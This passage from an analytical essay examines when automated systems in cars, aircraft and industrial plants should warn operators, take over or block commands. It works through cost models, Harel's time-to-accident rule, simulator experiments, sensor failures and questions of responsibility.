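False interventions would outnumber correct ones by about ten to one, even though the computer judges 99.9% of safe situations correctly. The two would be equal only if the false-alarm rate fell from 0.1% to about 0.01%.

Ten false interventions for each correct one may still be acceptable if they do little harm. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *d* the probability that the computer recognises it, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning in time. Let *H* be the harm done by an accident, *T* the cost of a false takeover and *W* the cost of a false warning. Compared with a warning, a takeover also prevents the accidents in which the driver would not have responded, but its false interventions cost more. It is the better choice if

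*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × (*T* − *W*).

P("NA"|NA) appears on both sides and cancels out. With the figures above, *H* must be at least 35 times *T* − *W*. A car that cuts its power in a car park easily meets this condition if doing so can prevent serious injuries, because a false takeover delays the driver by only a few seconds. An airliner that pushes its nose down to prevent a stall does not meet it, because a false takeover can kill as many people as the stall would.

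The condition also helps explain why taking over late can make sense. As an accident approaches, drivers have less time to respond to a warning, so *r* falls. If it falls to zero, the required ratio drops from 35 to about 11. The computer also has more evidence by then, which should reduce *f*. If *f* fell to 0.01% as well, a takeover would be worthwhile even if a false one were almost as harmful as the accident. But if the computer waits too long, it won't have enough time to prevent the accident, and the model doesn't account for this.

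False alarms can change *r* too. If drivers have heard so many needless warnings that only 40% respond, the warning prevents 38% of accidents instead of 66%. An automatic takeover works without the driver's response, but not if the driver has become annoyed enough to switch it off.

### Harel's time rule

Avi Harel works on preventing operating errors at the Israeli company Ergolight. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, he proposes that the operator lead as long as the predicted time to an accident is sufficient, while the machine helps by identifying the hazard and predicting the effects of possible responses. When the time becomes too short, the machine would override the operator.

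Harel's example is a system that normally runs at 10–40°C and becomes dangerous above 80°C. If it is now at 35°C and warming by 2°C a minute, the predicted time to accident is

(80 − 35) / 2 = 22.5 minutes.

Harel proposes that the system warn the operator at 60°C and enter a safe mode at 70°C. If the temperature rose by a steady 2°C a minute, it would reach those limits after 12.5 and 17.5 minutes, leaving five minutes for the safe mode to work. At 10°C a minute, the safe mode would have only one minute. A fixed temperature limit is therefore a poor substitute for a time limit when faults can develop at different speeds.

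The prediction assumes that the rate stays the same. If the rate instead increases by 0.5°C a minute every minute, the temperature after *t* minutes is 35 + 2*t* + 0.25*t*², which reaches 80°C after only 10 minutes.

Updating the prediction helps, but may not be enough. Suppose the machine needs six minutes to cool the system and takes over when the predicted time to the danger limit falls to six minutes. It does so after about 5.2 minutes, when the temperature is 52.3°C and rising by 4.6°C a minute. Because the warming is still accelerating, the system is only 4.8 minutes from the limit, so the takeover comes too late. Designers would need to add a margin for acceleration, but the machine would then also take over earlier in the many cases where the warming is steady.

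Harel also wants operators to be able to return quickly to manual control if the automation is wrong, but not by accident. One suggestion is to require both hands on the switch. This protects against slips, such as knocking a lever, but it would not stop an operator who had misread the situation and meant to switch.

Harel bases the rule on an analysis of accidents and reports no trials of it. Accident reports contain little about operators who made the right decision with almost no time left, so they can't show how often the rule would override someone who was about to succeed. Two of Harel's own cases also fit the rule badly. Harel thinks the automation took the lead too early at Habsheim, but the aircraft was seconds from the trees, when a time rule would favour the machine. On Air France 447, Harel blames the automation for handing control to pilots who could not cope, but they had more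 than four minutes before impact, so a rule based on that time would at first have left them in charge.

### Blocking commands that do not fit

Harel's more recent work aims to prevent wrong commands. *STPD* (Harel, 2026) proposes that designers define a limited set of operating scenarios and the commands and settings allowed in each. The system blocks any command that does not fit the current scenario. If it cannot tell which scenario applies, it enters a safe mode that permits only conservative actions. Harel's *Operation Design in Fifth Industrial Revolution Systems* describes a related design in which the computer works out the permitted commands before the operator chooses one. If the system breaks an operating rule, only recovery functions remain available.

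The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. *Enabling Seamless Operation* (Harel, 2024) describes two valid settings for the machine. X-ray treatment used a high-intensity beam with a tray in place, and electron treatment used a low-intensity beam with the tray out. In the accidents, the tray was out and the intensity was high. A rule permitting only the two valid combinations would have blocked this one. The same paper gives a reason to prefer blocks to frequent confirmation requests, which is that operators tend to approve such requests automatically.

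Defining scenarios also keeps the number of rules manageable. Ten components with four settings each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible combinations. With six scenarios, the designers need to choose only 60 settings, one for each component in each scenario. But this works only if they have anticipated the right scenarios. In an unforeseen emergency, the operator may need a command that the system has removed. A safe mode is reasonable for a radiotherapy machine because it can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. Harel leaves testing the proposal to future work.

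Millot and Vanderhaegen, in *Toward Cooperative and Human Error-Tolerant Systems*, propose a filter between the operator and the process that would check each command after the operator gives it and could correct or stop an erroneous one. Other safeguards would contain the effects of any error that got through. Millot and Vanderhaegen note that existing attempts rely on lists of prohibited commands for a particular setting, and that a more general filter would need better models of human error. Because breaking a rule can also be useful, they propose weighing an action's benefits and acceptable drawbacks if the operator keeps control against the damage if the operator loses it. This requires estimating the probability that the operator will succeed, which is hard in an unfamiliar situation.

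The abstract of *Human-machine cooperation* distinguishes "error resistance", which constrains people, from "error tolerance", which lets them cooperate with the machine. It suggests that the right balance depends on factors such as time pressure and danger. That is sensible, but a designer still needs to know how much time pressure or danger should change the balance.

Millot and Vanderhaegen also summarise an experiment on whether the person or the computer should divide up the work. Fifteen air traffic controllers handled heavy simulated traffic with 54 conflicts, in which aircraft were on course to come too close together. The computer could detect every conflict but resolve only those between two aircraft. In one version, the controllers chose which conflicts to give the computer and could change their choices. In the other, the computer allocated the conflicts according to its estimate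 of the workload, and the controllers could not change the allocation.

| Conflicts assigned to controllers | No computer help | Controllers allocate | Computer allocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 89% | 97% | 97% |
| Handled correctly, if detected | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| Detected and handled correctly | 73% | 85% | 92% |

Deciding what to delegate takes attention, and the controllers did better when the computer decided for them. This is some evidence against leaving every decision about control to the operator. But the controllers also had less to do when the computer resolved some of the conflicts, which could account for part of the improvement. And because the computer's detection was perfect, the experiment couldn't show what would happen if the computer missed a conflict or made a bad allocation that nobody could reverse.

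### Trading control when capacity runs low

A different rule uses the machine's remaining ability to respond. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, call this "capacity for maneuver". If an autopilot is using *u* units of control movement out of a maximum of *u*ₘₐₓ, the remaining share is

1 − |*u*| / *u*ₘₐₓ.

An autopilot using 2.4 units out of 3 has 20% left. An unusual change in this figure could prompt the pilot to take over before the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects.

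Eraslan and colleagues tested the idea with 15 people, including one pilot, who used a joystick to keep a ball on a moving target on a laptop screen. A sound was their cue to take over from the autopilot after a simulated fault. It was played either immediately, 1.1 seconds after the fault (when the capacity rule would have triggered it) or 5.5 seconds after. The average tracking error was 354 with the immediate signal, 348 with the 1.1-second signal and 383 with the late one, compared with 478 when the autopilot continued alone. The transfer was also smoothest at 1.1 seconds, when tracking error around the time of the fault increased by 26, compared with 82 for the immediate signal and 216 for the late one.

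Overall error did not differ significantly between the immediate signal and the capacity-based one, so the main result is that a late handback is worse. The autopilot also had fixed settings and could not adapt to the fault, which made it easier for people to outperform it.

In a second experiment, the autopilot kept control and ten people adjusted how far it could relax its target to preserve some capacity. With their help, it performed better than three autopilots working alone. But the participants had practised with suitable settings, and the screen showed them when each fault occurred and how severe it was. Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step and want larger trials in realistic flight simulators.

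### When the sensors are wrong

Inagaki and Sheridan's model allows for the computer misjudging a situation, but it treats the false-alarm rate as an average. A rate of 0.1% could mean that every car occasionally brakes for no reason, or that one car in a thousand has a stuck sensor and does so constantly. MCAS failed in the second way, with the same bad reading triggering it repeatedly. Designers therefore need to limit repeated interventions as well as the average rate. The model also assumes that errors in the computer's two judgements are independent, which is wrong if one fault affects both.

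Small errors, as well as large ones, can distort the predictions used in Harel's time rule. In the temperature example, suppose the system takes a reading every ten seconds and one is 1°C too high. The apparent rate jumps from 2°C to 8°C a minute, and the predicted time drops from 22.5 minutes to about 5.5. Estimating the rate from a longer series of readings would smooth out the error but also delay the response to a real acceleration.

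When sensors predict different times until an accident, Harel would use the shortest, so that the takeover doesn't come too late. This makes false takeovers more likely. If each of ten sensors independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly predicting an imminent accident, there is about a 1% chance that at least one will. Requiring two sensors to agree would greatly reduce this risk, but the system could then miss a danger that only one sensor can detect.

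Even sensors that agree can be wrong. One of Harel's cases is Aeroperú flight 603, which crashed into the sea in 1996, killing all 70 people on board. Maintenance workers had left tape over the ports that supply pressure for the altitude and speed readings. A time to impact calculated from those readings could have been badly wrong, no matter how many displays the computer compared.

Harel acknowledges that the 2026 framework does not solve the problem of defective sensors. On the Therac-25, for example, a block would have worked only if the machine had correctly detected the tray's position. Measuring an autopilot's remaining capacity avoids part of the problem, because it can show that the autopilot is near its limits even if nobody knows why. But it probably would not have helped on Air France 447, where the speed readings failed while the control surfaces still worked.

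Giving the operator final authority does not protect against faulty sensors either. The crew at Three Mile Island had final authority, but their water gauge misled them.

### When the operator's intention is unclear

In Inagaki and Sheridan's braking case, the computer does not need to infer what the driver intends, because it can measure whether the driver is braking and few drivers want to hit the car ahead. In the lane-change case, the computer has to predict the driver's action and judge whether the driver would still want to change lanes after noticing the other car. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that one threshold could satisfy everybody, because drivers differ in skill and in how they judge risk. This is a good reason to allow more takeovers for missing actions than hard blocks on deliberate ones.

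Mavridou and colleagues found the same gap in other fields. Only nine of their 361 requirements dealt with monitoring human performance. All five specialists they interviewed considered such monitoring essential but thought a person's intention or understanding was difficult to assess.

A time rule can sometimes avoid the question by waiting until no sensible operator would continue, as Auto GCAS does. This is harder when skilled operators deliberately work close to the limit, because their normal behaviour may look like the start of an accident.

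A command filter needs information about the purpose of the operation. Harel's example is a friendly-fire incident near Kandahar in 2001, in which a GPS unit reset after someone changed its battery and gave its own position instead of the target's. Harel's rule would prevent anyone from arming the weapon unless the unit was in targeting mode and the target was hostile. A computer can easily check the mode, but whether the target is hostile may depend on someone's judgement, and if that person wrongly judges it hostile, the filter will allow the attack.

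The operator's intention matters much less when a command has no legitimate use in the current situation. In 1967 the supertanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto a reef off Cornwall after a lever setting meant for maintenance had disconnected the steering wheel from the rudder. A hard block on that setting while the ship was under way would not have required inferring the captain's plan. A block on Bithumb paying out more coins than it held would have been similarly safe.

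### Who is responsible after a takeover

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, as Inagaki and Sheridan quote it, requires drivers to be able to perform all necessary manoeuvres at all times. If this means the driver must always be in control, it rules out automatic takeover. Inagaki and Sheridan reply that when an accident develops too quickly for a person to respond, it may be unwise to hold the operator responsible simply because they had all the authority. This argument is persuasive, but it does not settle who is responsible when the machine acts.

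If a takeover or hard block causes harm that the operator could not prevent, it makes sense to hold responsible the people who designed, approved and maintained the system, because they chose the threshold and could have tested it. Responsibility is less clear when an operator overrides a correct soft block. The operator bears some of it, but the designers share it if frequent false blocks have taught operators to override every block.

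Harel's time rule holds the operator responsible before the takeover and the machine's makers responsible afterwards. This division is less simple in practice, because the operator may leave the machine too little time to recover, or the machine may warn the operator too late. Handback has a similar problem. FlightGlobal describes pilots who delegate functions to automation but still feel responsible for the flight and confident that they can regain control on demand. Air France 447 is a reason to doubt that they can. It would be unfair to hold someone fully responsible after a handback if they have had only seconds to understand the problem.

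Investigators can resolve such cases only if they know who had control at each moment, what the machine predicted and what it showed the operator. Harel wants systems to record their activity during normal use, including near misses, but notes that developers may avoid building recording tools, partly because they fear being held accountable. If so, regulators may have to require the recordings before they allow a machine to take over.
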